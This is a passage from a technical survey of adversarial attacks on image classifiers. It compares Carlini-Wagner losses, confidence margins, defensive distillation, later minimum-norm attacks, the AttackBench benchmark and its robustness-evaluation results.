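The final attack uses $f_6$, with −κ in place of zero. The clearest comparison is $f_2$, which has the same form but uses probabilities instead of logits. Against random targets, $f_2$ succeeded in 44% of cases and $f_6$ in all of them. The short distances for $f_2$ against the hardest targets are misleading because they come only from the 18% of cases where it succeeded. The formula printed for $f_5$ takes the logarithm of a negative number, so it presumably contains a misprint.

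Carlini and Wagner explain the differences by how the gradient changes during the search. The target's logit rises almost linearly along a straight line from a clean image to its adversarial example, so the target's probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. They measured an average gradient of about $2^{-20}$ near the clean image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example. $c$ therefore has to be very large to move the image at all (a million on average for $f_4$), but this weight is far too large near the boundary. The gradient of the logit gap changes much less, so one value of $c$ can work throughout.

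Carlini and Wagner apply the same argument to cross-entropy, the standard training loss and the usual choice in earlier attacks, and call it the worst performer. The table doesn't quite show this. Cross-entropy always succeeded, with distances 25% to 29% longer than those of $f_6$. The argument also fits cross-entropy poorly in a targeted attack, where the loss is $-\log p_t$. The logarithm cancels the flatness of $p_t$ near zero, so the gradient is large when the target is unlikely.

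The linear example suggests a better explanation. Cross-entropy keeps falling after the target becomes the top class, because a probability of 0.9 gives a lower loss than 0.6. The stopping point therefore depends on $c$. With cross-entropy, the attack stops exactly on the boundary, at a distance of 2, when $c$ = 3.2, but at about 2.55 when $c$ = 10. With the logit gap and κ = 0, it stops at 2 for both values, so an imprecise search over $c$ does not increase the distance.

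In an untargeted attack, the flat start does affect cross-entropy, because the attacker raises $-\log p_y$, the loss for the correct class. Croce and Hein (2020) show in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that the gradient of this loss approaches zero when $p_y$ is close to 1, which is common for clean images. Rony and colleagues add that the loss can grow by several orders of magnitude during the search, which makes it hard to choose a step size.

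The method for keeping pixels valid mattered less. With $f_6$ and random targets, Carlini and Wagner measured average distances of 3.47 with tanh, 3.41 with clipping after each step, and 4.11 with clipping inside the objective. All these distances are useful mainly for ranking the options, since the finished attack reached much shorter distances on MNIST.

### Distances with κ = 0

Carlini and Wagner tested the finished attack with κ = 0 on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the network Inception v3 had classified correctly. They targeted all nine wrong classes on the two smaller datasets and 100 random ones on ImageNet. The L2 attack succeeded every time, even after rounding pixel values to 8 bits. The table compares its average L2 distances with those of their implementation of DeepFool.

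| Dataset | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target | DeepFool (untargeted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 2.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 0.91 |

A random target required 1.3 times the distance of the easiest one on MNIST, 1.9 times on CIFAR-10 and 3 times on ImageNet. The hardest target required 1.9, 3 and 7 times the easiest target's distance. Part of the increase across datasets comes from the test's design. The easiest of 100 targets tends to be closer than the easiest of nine. On CIFAR-10, the network was only 80% accurate, and an image that it already misclassifies needs no change in the easiest case.

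Rony and colleagues similarly found that targeted attacks needed larger perturbations than attacks using the untargeted loss. On MNIST, the average distance rose from 1.40 for untargeted attacks to 1.95 across all targets and 2.54 for the hardest target. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.15, 0.28 and 0.39. With less computation, targeting lowered the success rate. Limited to 100 steps and a fixed $c$, the attack succeeded on 99.4% of MNIST images when untargeted but on only 31.7% with the hardest target.

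The advantage over DeepFool is less certain than it appears from the table. DeepFool gets one attempt per image, while the easiest-target figure is the best of nine or 100 attempts. Using another implementation of DeepFool, Rony and colleagues found average distances on CIFAR-10 of 0.18 for DeepFool and 0.15 for the Carlini-Wagner attack, a much smaller difference than the table's 0.85 against 0.17. On ImageNet, DeepFool's average was shorter, at 0.38 against 0.47, though it failed on 1.5% of the images. The Carlini-Wagner attack had a clear advantage on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks, with an average distance of 0.69 against DeepFool's 1.49.

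Distances can't be compared directly across datasets because the images differ in size. If the easiest-target distance is spread evenly over all pixel values, each value changes by about 12 brightness levels out of 255 on MNIST, 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and 0.16 on ImageNet. Newer solvers have overtaken the attack, including the four that lead *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), a benchmark of 102 attacks.

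The same $f$ works under other norms, but the distance term needs more care. Under L-infinity, a penalty on the largest change affects only one pixel value at a time, so the optimiser tends to alternate between two values without making progress. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold and lower the threshold by 10% whenever all changes are below it. Their L0 attack runs the L2 attack repeatedly, each time restoring and freezing the pixel whose change contributes least, until the L2 attack fails.

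### Converting between overshoot and confidence

In a linear classifier with two classes, DeepFool's overshoot η and the confidence margin κ are directly related. Let $m$ be the clean image's logit gap and $\lVert w\rVert_2$ the length of the gap's gradient. The boundary is at a distance of $m / \lVert w\rVert_2$, and the two attacks end at

$$(1 + \eta)\,\frac{m}{\lVert w\rVert_2} \quad \text{(DeepFool)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{m + \kappa}{\lVert w\rVert_2} \quad \text{(Carlini-Wagner)}.$$

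DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack give the wrong class the same lead when κ = η*m*. In the example with a gap of 5 and a gradient of length 2.5, the boundary is at a distance of 2. DeepFool's 2% overshoot moves the image to 2.04, where the wrong class leads by 0.1 logits and has a probability of about 52.5%. With κ = 5, the image has to move a distance of 4, where the wrong class has a probability of about 99.3%. DeepFool would need an overshoot of 100% (η = 1) to produce the same lead.

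The overshoot is a fraction of the clean gap, while κ is an absolute number of logits, so the conversion between them differs for each image. The next table keeps the gradient at 2.5 and varies the clean gap.

| Clean gap | Distance to boundary | Lead with η = 0.02 | Distance with κ = 5 | η equivalent to κ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 2.4 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.1 | 4 | 1 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.4 | 10 | 0.25 |

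A fixed η produces the least confident errors on the images that were easiest to attack, while a fixed κ makes all errors equally confident but adds proportionally the most distance for the images closest to the boundary. In a deep network the conversion is approximate, because the gradient changes along the way and DeepFool's last step can land well past the boundary before the overshoot is added.

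### Kappa and the scale of the logits

Multiplying all the logits in the linear example by a positive number $a$ shows how strongly the effect of κ depends on their scale. The gap becomes $5a$ and the gradient $2.5a$. The boundary stays at 2, and the required distance is

$$\frac{5a + \kappa}{2.5a} = 2 + \frac{\kappa}{2.5a}.$$

With κ = 5, this distance is 4 for the original network, 2.2 if the logits are multiplied by ten and 22 if they are divided by ten. DeepFool with η = 0.02 ends at 2.04 in all three cases. The wrong class has a probability of 99.3% at each of the three κ = 5 endpoints, because each network computes probabilities from its own logits. A high probability therefore does not show that an image lies far beyond the boundary. Stating κ as a multiple of each network's typical logit margin would remove the dependence on scale.

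With κ = 0 the scale has no effect on the ideal solution, but it still affects the search. The smallest $c$ that works in the example is $1.6/a$, so an attacker who keeps $c$ fixed may fail on a network with small logits. Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling could in principle cause gradient masking even with a loss based on logits.

Defenders can also exploit this dependence. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes multiplying the logits by a random positive factor to protect a network from attackers who can see its scores but not its gradients. The scaling never changes the predicted label, but it randomly changes the gap between class scores that guides the attacker, so a perturbation that narrows the true gap can appear to widen it.

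### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation is a training method that greatly enlarges a network's logits, and its early success depended on this side effect. It uses a softmax with a temperature $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A higher $T$ makes the probabilities more even. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) describes how the defender trains a first network at a high temperature and records its probabilities for the training images. The defender then trains a second network at the same temperature, using these probabilities as labels. The second network classifies new images at the usual temperature of 1.

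*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) introduced the method and reported that it reduced an attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on one network and from 87.89% to 5.11% on another. Accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. The softer labels were meant to prevent overfitting and so remove the blind spots where adversarial examples lie.

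*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) gives a simpler explanation. During training, the softmax divides the logits by $T$, so the network learns logits about $T$ times larger. At test time, the logits are not divided. Carlini and Wagner measured the average L1 norm of the logits (the sum of their absolute values) as 5.8 for an ordinary MNIST network and 482 for one distilled at $T$ = 100, about 83 times as large.

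Logits this large break attacks that use the softmax output. If the top class leads by 500 logits, each rival has a probability of at most $e^{-500}$, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient also becomes zero, so the attacker has no direction to follow. The adversarial examples still exist, and dividing the logits by $T$ before the softmax makes most gradients usable again. With this change and two smaller ones, the attack that distillation had stopped succeeded on 96.4% of images by changing 4.7% of the pixels. The fast gradient sign method still failed after the division, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

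Their L2 attack needed no such repair. Its loss takes the logits directly, and the search over $c$ adjusts to their scale. It succeeded on every image, with these average distances:

| Network | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| MNIST, distilled | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10, distilled | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.92 |

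Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. That is fair for MNIST, where distances grew by 12% to 25% and varying the temperature from 1 to 100 had no clear effect on distance (a correlation of −0.05). On CIFAR-10 the distances roughly doubled, which is more than the "slightly worse" performance they describe. The changes to the images were still tiny, since a distance of 0.60 is equivalent to changing every pixel value by less than 3 levels out of 255.

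These tests used κ = 0, where the scale of the logits does not affect what counts as success. The same positive κ would have set very different requirements on ordinary and distilled networks. If distillation multiplied all the logits in the linear example by 83, κ = 5 would require a distance of 2.02 instead of 4, and a distance of 4 would correspond to κ = 415. Real distillation is not an exact rescaling, so these numbers only indicate the size of the effect. Carlini and Wagner also used larger values of κ on an ordinary network to make examples that transferred to a distilled network.

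Large logits can make a network seem more robust than it is, even without distillation. Croce and Hein attacked a published CIFAR-10 defence with projected gradient descent, a fixed-budget attack that takes repeated gradient steps and returns the image to the allowed range after each one. With cross-entropy as the loss, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) reports strong robustness in networks trained at high temperatures, but also small and poorly directed gradients for projected gradient descent. Distillation produced the same combination, so such results should be tested again with a loss on the logits.

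## Later pixel attacks: smaller perturbations and margin losses

DeepFool is fast but often ends far from the nearest boundary point. The Carlini-Wagner attack gets closer, but it repeats its whole search for every value of the weight $c$. Later minimum-norm attacks are designed to find a small perturbation in a single run. Fixed-budget attacks don't need $c$, since the budget already limits the distance, but many of them use Carlini and Wagner's loss on the gap between logits.

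### MarginAttack: to the boundary, then back towards the clean image

Zhang and colleagues built their attack, MarginAttack, from two alternating moves. Its target surface lies slightly beyond the decision boundary, where

$$h(x) = m(x) + 0.01 = 0$$

and $m(x)$ is the logit margin. On this surface a wrong class leads by 0.01 logits, which makes it about 1% more probable than the correct class. The offset is equivalent to a κ of 0.01.

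The restoration move takes the image towards this surface by the shortest route that a linear approximation suggests:

$$z = x - \alpha\, \frac{h(x)}{\lVert \nabla h(x)\rVert_2^2}\, \nabla h(x).$$

With α = 1, which Zhang and colleagues used under L2, this is a DeepFool step. DeepFool would stop once the label changed, but MarginAttack continues with a projection move, which shortens the perturbation while leaving the logit gap roughly unchanged. The perturbation at $z$ has a part along the gradient of $h$ and a part perpendicular to it. Only the part along the gradient changes the gap, so the attack can reduce the perpendicular part.

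In the SuperDeepFool example, the perturbation is (0.3, 0.4) and the gradient points along the second pixel. SuperDeepFool removes the whole sideways part at once. A projection move that removes half of it gives (0.15, 0.4) and cuts the perturbation's length from 0.5 to 0.43. Because the boundary curves, the move also pushes the image slightly off it, and the next restoration move corrects this. The projection moves shrink as the attack proceeds, so the image settles. Under L-infinity, Zhang and colleagues had better results when they fixed how much the perturbation should shrink and accepted some change in the gap.

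In the first ten restoration moves, the attack compares the distances to several rival classes, as DeepFool does. After that, it moves toward the wrong class with the highest logit, since by then that class is usually also the nearest. The last 20 moves are all restoration moves, so that the final image is on the wrong side of the boundary.

Zhang and colleagues proved that MarginAttack converges to a locally shortest perturbation if the perturbed image enters a suitable neighbourhood of it. In that neighbourhood, the gradient must be neither too large nor close to zero, the boundary must not bend away more sharply than the ball around the clean image, and there must be only one optimum. The gradient may jump, as in networks with ReLU units (which set negative values to zero). Unlike the DeepFool proof described earlier, this proof covers where on the boundary the attack ends up. It does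 not guarantee that the attack will reach such a neighbourhood, or that no other part of the boundary is closer.

The table gives the share of images on which each attack found a perturbation within an L2 budget, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The times are for one batch of 200 images, or 100 for ImageNet.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 1.73 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.10 | ImageNet, ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 69.9%, 1.1 s | 52.6%, 21 s | 66.3%, 44 s |
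| Carlini-Wagner, 5 values of *c* | 85.9%, 9.0 s | 71.7%, 169 s | 71.0%, 872 s |
| Carlini-Wagner, 10 values of *c* | 86.0%, 16 s | 71.8%, 350 s | not run |
| MarginAttack | 88.4%, 3.0 s | 73.9%, 51 s | 74.9%, 249 s |

Zhang and colleagues measured the times on shorter runs than the success rates. For the success rates on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they gave the Carlini-Wagner attack ten times as many steps and MarginAttack ten random starts instead of one. Since both increases are tenfold, the ratio between the two attacks' times should be about right.

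These figures also show that a weak attack can make a classifier look much more robust than it is. At this budget, the CIFAR-10 network keeps 47% accuracy under DeepFool, but only 28% under the Carlini-Wagner attack and 26% under MarginAttack.

### Replacing the search over *c*

**DDN** (decoupled direction and norm), by Rony and colleagues, removes $c$. At each step it moves the image along the gradient of the classification loss, scaled to a chosen length, and then rescales the whole perturbation to a set radius. If the current image is adversarial, the radius for the next step shrinks by 5%; if not, it grows by 5%. The gradient therefore determines only the perturbation's direction, while past successes and failures determine its length. The search eventually moves back and forth across the boundary, and DDN returns the closest adversarial image it found.

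**FAB** (fast adaptive boundary), by Croce and Hein, stays closer to DeepFool. It approximates the boundary near the current image with a flat surface and finds two points on that surface, the one nearest the current image and the one nearest the clean image. The next image is a weighted average of the two, which keeps pulling the search towards the clean image. A plain DeepFool step uses only the first point, so it doesn't correct for drift away from the clean image. Whenever FAB finds an adversarial image, it moves a tenth of the way back to the clean one and continues from there.

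**FMN** (fast minimum-norm) combines a moving radius with the logit gap. Until its first success, it sets the radius to DeepFool's estimate of the distance to the boundary, which is the remaining gap divided by the length of the gradient. After that, as Scionis and colleagues describe, the radius shrinks towards the shortest perturbation found so far when the current image is adversarial and grows when it is not. These adjustments get smaller over the run. At every step, FMN moves the image along the gradient and returns it to the ball of the current radius. Only this last operation depends on the norm, so the same method works for L0, L1 (the sum of the absolute changes), L2 and L-infinity.

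Other solvers keep a weight like $c$ but update it during the search. Primal-dual methods such as PDPGD raise the weight on misclassification while the classifier still labels the image correctly and lower it afterwards, so one run replaces Carlini and Wagner's nine. σ-zero (2025) is designed for the L0 norm, which counts changed pixels. That count has no useful gradient, so σ-zero minimises a smooth approximation of it and sets the smallest changes back to zero.

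In 2026 Scionis and colleagues introduced APGD-min. It is based on APGD, Croce and Hein's version of projected gradient descent with an automatically adjusted step size. APGD needs a fixed budget, so measuring the distance to the boundary with it requires repeated runs at different budgets. APGD-min starts from an estimate of that distance and then adapts the radius by FMN's rule. At set checkpoints it can halve the step size and restart from the best adversarial image. Its strength as a single attack is unclear because Scionis and colleagues didn't publish a separate score for it, but it received a large share of the computation in their ensembles.

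### AttackBench and the cost of a bad implementation

Researchers who introduce an attack usually choose the networks, settings and competing attacks used to evaluate it. Cinà and colleagues designed AttackBench to compare attacks under the same conditions. They ran 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, all untargeted, on five CIFAR-10 networks, and the better-performing ones on four ImageNet networks.

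Each attack may make at most 2,000 queries per image, and each forward or backward pass through the network counts as one query. Counting steps would be unfair because some attacks use several passes per step. After the last query, the benchmark returns correct predictions and zero gradients, so the attack can finish running but gets no further information. The benchmark also records the closest adversarial image found at any point, since some programs return their last image even if an earlier one was better. Fixed-budget attacks are included by searching for the smallest ε at which they succeed.

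The score, called optimality, compares each attack with an ideal attack that takes, for every image, the shortest perturbation that any of the implementations found. Let $A$ be the area under an attack's curve of accuracy against ε, $A_*$ the same area for the ideal attack, $\rho$ the accuracy on clean images, and $\varepsilon_0$ the budget at which the ideal attack brings accuracy to zero. Then

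$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_*}.$$

Suppose a network classifies two images correctly, and the shortest known perturbations are 0.1 and 0.3. Then $\varepsilon_0$ is 0.3, and $A_*$ is the average distance, 0.2. An attack that finds 0.15 and 0.3 has an area of 0.225, so its score is 0.075/0.1, or 75%. Its average distance is only 12.5% longer than the shortest known average, even though the score is 25 points below 100%. The score is relative to the attacks in the pool, and would fall if someone found shorter perturbations.

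The next table gives the L2 scores, in percent, on the five CIFAR-10 networks. The software library is in brackets. The averages for Carlini-Wagner and FAB are calculated from the five scores.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Certified defence | Confidence-calibrated training | Obscured gradients | Adversarial training | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool (Foolbox) | 67.2 | 57.6 | 27.1 | 0.9 | 50.0 | 40.6 |
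| FAB (AdvLib) | 96.9 | 86.1 | 97.4 | 1.2 | 95.6 | 75.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner (AdvLib) | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 94.4 | 81.8 |
| FMN (AdvLib) | 97.5 | 85.2 | 93.7 | 81.2 | 96.4 | 90.8 |
| DDN (Foolbox) | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 |
| APGD (original code) | 97.9 | 81.1 | 96.6 | 92.8 | 96.0 | 92.9 |

On the ordinary network, every attack except DeepFool comes within a few points of the best known result, but the attacks differ more on the defended networks. FAB nearly matches DDN on four networks but, like DeepFool, fails on the one whose design obscures gradients. Both FAB and DeepFool rely on a linear estimate of where the boundary is, and that estimate is probably useless on that network. The Carlini-Wagner attack had only 2,000 queries for its whole search over $c$, far fewer than Carlini and Wagner allowed, so its scores are a lower limit on its performance. MarginAttack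 was not tested.

Under L0, σ-zero scored 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and FMN scored 85.3%. Nearly all the top-ranked attacks rescale the gradient so that the length of the step doesn't depend on how steep the loss is. The leaders all reduce the step size during the run.

The choice of library could matter as much as the choice of attack. Under L1, the original APGD code scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while the version in the ART library scored about 26%. The ART version started from five random points by default instead of one, and used up its queries before it tried smaller budgets. Under L2, Foolbox's version of FMN averaged 54% over the five networks, while AdvLib's averaged 90.8%. Some implementations of FAB and the Carlini-Wagner attack also compute the gradients of two logits separately, although one backward pass would be enough.

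Cinà and colleagues count five programming errors and describe three of them. The original code for one attack crashes unless every image in the batch is misclassified at the start. The TorchAttacks library's version of DeepFool can fail on certain labels, and Foolbox's L0 version of FMN can crash during its projection step.

In one L-infinity test, TorchAttacks' APGD failed without crashing. It made a single forward pass, computed no gradient and "succeeded" on 10.1% of images, presumably those the network already misclassified. When the researchers gave it one image at a time instead of a batch, it scored 98.5% on CIFAR-10. A user who ran it on batches without checking would have greatly overestimated the networks' robustness.

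*Evaluating the Evaluators*, the 2025 successor paper, argues from these results that a certificate of robustness is only as reliable as the attack used to obtain it. It adds no experiments, but recommends validating library code before using it.

### How much robustness one attack overstates

Even a correct and strong attack misses some adversarial examples. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) show this directly. They attacked an ImageNet vision transformer under an L1 budget of 20. APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images and FMN on 76.0%. When they also forbade any single colour value to change by more than 4/255, APGD's success rate rose to 67.3%. Every perturbation allowed under this extra limit was also allowed without it, so the original APGD run had missed adversarial examples within the L1 budget.

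One remedy is to combine attacks and keep the best result for each image. AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's standard test, does this at one fixed perturbation budget with four attacks: APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with a margin loss, FAB, and Square, a random search that uses no gradients.

Scionis and colleagues built ensembles of minimum-norm attacks to get accuracy at every perturbation size. They started with seven solvers and added random restarts and targeted runs. A greedy algorithm then repeatedly gave more queries to whichever attack raised the average optimality most per query. They chose the ensembles on 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others, with totals of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image.

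At 12,000 queries, the ensembles matched or exceeded AutoAttack's optimality on all 13 test networks under L1, on 12 under L2 and on 10 under L-infinity. Their advantage was smaller at the single budget AutoAttack normally uses. There, they lowered measured accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points more than AutoAttack under L2 and 0.6 more under L1, but AutoAttack was ahead by 0.2 points under L-infinity.

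The largest L2 difference was on an ImageNet network that kept 20.3% accuracy against AutoAttack and 15.5% against the ensemble. AutoAttack used only about 2,200 queries per image on this network, so part of the gain came from extra computation. On some networks, the ensemble used fewer queries than AutoAttack. One CIFAR-10 network kept 64.6% accuracy after about 6,400 queries of AutoAttack and 63.5% after at most 4,000 of the ensemble.

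The best ensemble doesn't always include the attacks that score best on their own. DDN tied for the highest average score in AttackBench's L2 test on CIFAR-10, yet it gets no queries in the L2 ensembles, presumably because the other members do well on the same images. Some attacks get only 100 or 200 queries, enough to catch a few images that the others miss.

All seven solvers in these tests follow gradients, so Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the solvers cannot faithfully evaluate a defence that hides or breaks gradients. AutoAttack includes Square, a gradient-free attack, to test such defences.

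### Margin losses inside projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent needs a loss to increase within the budget. Cross-entropy is the usual choice, and its gradient is

$$\nabla(-\log p_y) = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,(\nabla z_i - \nabla z_y).$$

Each wrong class pulls on the image in proportion to its probability. With logits of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "truck", "dog" has a weight of 0.12 and "truck" 0.02. If "cat" led by 20 logits, no rival's weight could exceed about two billionths. A margin loss uses only the strongest rival and gives it a weight of 1, however far behind it is:

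$$\text{maximise} \quad \min\Big(\max_{i \neq y} z_i(x') - z_y(x'),\; \kappa\Big) \quad \text{with } \lVert x' - x\rVert_p \leq \varepsilon.$$

This is Carlini and Wagner's loss with its sign reversed, but κ has a different role. In projected gradient descent, any wrong label within the budget normally counts as success, and no distance term pulls the image back toward the original. Here κ only caps the loss, so once the lead reaches κ, the gradient is zero and the image stops changing.

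For example, in the linear classifier from the previous section, the correct class leads by 5 logits, the gap has a gradient of length 2.5, and the boundary is at a distance of 2. With an L2 budget of 4, the wrong class can lead by at most 2.5 × 4 − 5 = 5 logits. With very small steps, an attack with κ = 0 stops at a distance of 2, and one with κ = 2 stops at 2.8. With κ = 10, the attack uses the full budget and reaches a lead of 5, half of κ. All three attacks succeed, so they have the same success rate. A κ above the largest reachable lead has no effect, so a reported "κ = 50" for such an attack may just mean that the loss was not capped.

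### Dividing out the scale of the logits

AutoAttack's margin loss, the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), has no κ. Croce and Hein divide the gap by the difference between the highest and the third-highest logit:

$$\text{DLR}(x) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

For the logits 5, 3 and 1, with "cat" correct, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by ten gives −20/40, which is also −0.5, and adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the loss. The loss is negative when the predicted label is correct and positive when it is wrong.

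Scale matters most for cross-entropy, whose gradient can vanish when the logits are large. Rescaling the logits changes the length of a plain logit gap's gradient but not its direction, and the usual L-infinity step uses only the sign of each entry. The division therefore protects mainly against extreme rescaling, where numbers become too small for the computer to represent. It also makes loss values comparable between networks.

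Because of the denominator, an attack can raise the DLR loss without bringing "dog" any closer to overtaking "cat". If the logit of "truck" falls from 1 to 0, the loss rises from −0.5 to −0.4. At the logits 5, 3 and 1, its gradient puts as much weight on lowering "truck" as on lowering "cat". The weight on "truck" shrinks relative to the weight on "cat" as the gap between "cat" and "dog" closes. When the two are tied, the weight on "truck" is zero and the loss has the same gradient direction as the plain gap.

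The minimum-margin attack also drops the cap and maximizes the lead. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models*, restate its aim as finding the "most adversarial example", the image within the budget for which the strongest wrong class has the largest lead over the correct one. The attack targets promising wrong classes in turn and keeps the result with the largest lead. An ordinary fixed-budget test records only success or failure, whereas the minimum-margin criterion also ranks successful images by the size of the lead and failed ones by how close they came to succeeding.

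Gao and colleagues define the lead in terms of the network's probabilities, and a definition based on logits can choose a different image. Suppose a network has three classes. In one image, two wrong classes each lead the correct class by 3 logits. In another, one wrong class leads by 2 logits and the third class is far behind. The first image has the larger lead in logits, but the second has the larger lead in probability (0.76 versus 0.46), because the two wrong classes in the first image split most of the probability between them.

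### Cross-entropy and margin losses compared

Neither kind of loss is consistently better in tests. Zhang and colleagues list results on an MNIST network trained to resist L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. With changes limited to that size, projected gradient descent succeeded on 10.38% of images with cross-entropy and 10.29% with the Carlini-Wagner loss. Another first-order attack on the logit difference reached 11.15%, and MarginAttack reached 11.16%. The search method evidently mattered more here than the loss.

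AttackBench reports a much larger difference. AdvLib's APGD, which uses the DLR loss by default, scored 95.9% under L2 and 97.0% under L-infinity on ImageNet. The original code, run with cross-entropy, scored 36.2% and 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues point to the loss when describing this gap, but the two implementations may differ in other ways.

The CIFAR-10 results are a reason for some caution about blaming the loss. Under L2, the original code with cross-entropy averaged 92.9%, and AdvLib's version with DLR averaged 90.8%. Cross-entropy scored higher on four of the five networks, all but the one with obscured gradients, where DLR scored 95.8% and cross-entropy 92.8%.

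The algorithm Scionis and colleagues used to build their ensembles could drop either cross-entropy or DLR, but at 12,000 queries it kept both under all three norms where APGD-min was available. It gave cross-entropy more queries under L1 (5,000 against 4,000) and DLR more under L2 (1,800 against 1,100) and L-infinity (4,300 against 3,200). Each loss evidently finds adversarial examples that the other misses, so running both is safer than choosing one, particularly on a network whose logits may be unusually large.

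### DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner as baselines today

SuperDeepFool finds much shorter perturbations than DeepFool on deep networks, so beating DeepFool is weak evidence that a new attack is strong. DeepFool remains useful for quickly finding an upper bound on the input margin, or as a starting point for a better search. If it fails to find a small perturbation on a defended network, we learn very little about that network's robustness, because DeepFool's AttackBench scores on defended networks ranged from 0.9% to 57.6%.

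The Carlini-Wagner attack is still a reasonable baseline for ordinary classifiers. It came within two points of DDN on the undefended CIFAR-10 network, even with a restricted search. But it was 30 points behind on the network with a certified defence, so testing a claim of robustness requires a stronger method, such as AutoAttack or an ensemble of minimum-norm attacks. Among single L2 attacks, DDN and APGD have performed best.

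A comparison with the Carlini-Wagner attack also depends heavily on that attack's settings, so the result is hard to interpret unless the paper gives the library, the number of steps and the number of values of $c$ tried. Kappa should be zero when the other attack accepts any wrong label. Otherwise the Carlini-Wagner attack's distances may be larger because its task is harder, not because its search is worse.

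## What a larger confidence margin buys and what it costs

An attack with κ = 0 leaves the image almost exactly on the decision boundary, where a slight change to the image or the network can restore the right label. In the earlier linear example, the correct class leads by 5 logits and the boundary is at a distance of 2. Suppose a second network has its boundary at 2.2. With κ = 0, the attack moves the image by 2 and fools only the first network. Raising κ to 1 makes the perturbation 20% longer, at 2.4, which is enough to fool both.

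### Rounding to whole brightness levels

Attacks treat pixel values as real numbers, but ordinary image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255. Rounding changes each value by at most 0.5 on that scale, which matters most when the perturbation is about that size.

Suppose a linear classifier favors the correct class for a CIFAR-10 image by 5 logits, and the gradient of that gap has length 50 and is equally large in all 3,072 values. The boundary is then 0.1 away, and the shortest perturbation that reaches it changes every value by 0.46 levels, so rounding restores the clean image exactly. With κ = 0.5, every value changes by 0.51 levels, which rounding increases to a full level, putting the wrong class ahead by 5.9 logits. Real perturbations are uneven, so rounding removes some changes and enlarges others.

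Carlini and Wagner expected rounding to do only slight damage. When rounding made an attack fail, they repaired the image with a greedy search that changed one pixel value at a time, which never failed. They also noted that rounding rarely affects the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.1, which moves each value by about 25 levels.

Published tools were much more fragile. In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) tested 20 of them, and 14 succeeded less often once the images were converted to whole numbers. Success rates fell by more than 50% for eight tools and more than 70% for six, and in some cases from 100% to 10%. Only one of the 14, the fast gradient sign method, could avoid the problem through its settings. Three others could reduce it, but only by running more slowly or changing the image more visibly. Bu and colleagues therefore built an attack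 that searches whole-number images directly, and it succeeded nearly every time.

Other researchers choose the rounding more carefully. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) picks each pixel's value from a few whole numbers around the attack's result. *DMS* (2024) rounds a value up if the gradient of the attack's loss is positive and down if it is negative. A value of 120.3 with a positive gradient becomes 121, although ordinary rounding would give 120. In a linear classifier, this rule never reduces the wrong class's lead, and it moves each value by less than one level. When rounding is the only problem, the rule often distorts the image less than a large κ does.

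### JPEG compression

JPEG compression converts each block of 8 by 8 pixels into 64 frequency coefficients and rounds each coefficient to a multiple of a chosen step. The conversion is linear, so each coefficient of the altered image is the sum of the clean image's coefficient and the perturbation's. *Feature Distillation* (2018), which adapts JPEG as a defence, notes that a step larger than the perturbation's coefficient can ideally eliminate that coefficient. For example, if the step is 10, a clean coefficient of 20 and a perturbation coefficient of 3 add up to 23, which compression rounds back to 20.

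Compression can also make the perturbation larger. With a quantization step of 10, for example, a clean coefficient of 24 rounds to 20 and an altered one of 27 rounds to 30, so a difference of 3 becomes a difference of 10. To prevent this, *Feature Distillation* proposes compressing the clean images beforehand. Their coefficients are then multiples of the step, and any perturbation smaller than half a step disappears when the images are compressed again. This works only if the defender handles the images before the attacker does. A larger κ generally gives the perturbation larger coefficients, so fewer of them disappear.

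### Transfer between two MNIST networks

An attacker who cannot see the target network can make adversarial examples on another network and hope they transfer to the target. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review of such attacks, calls this other network the surrogate.

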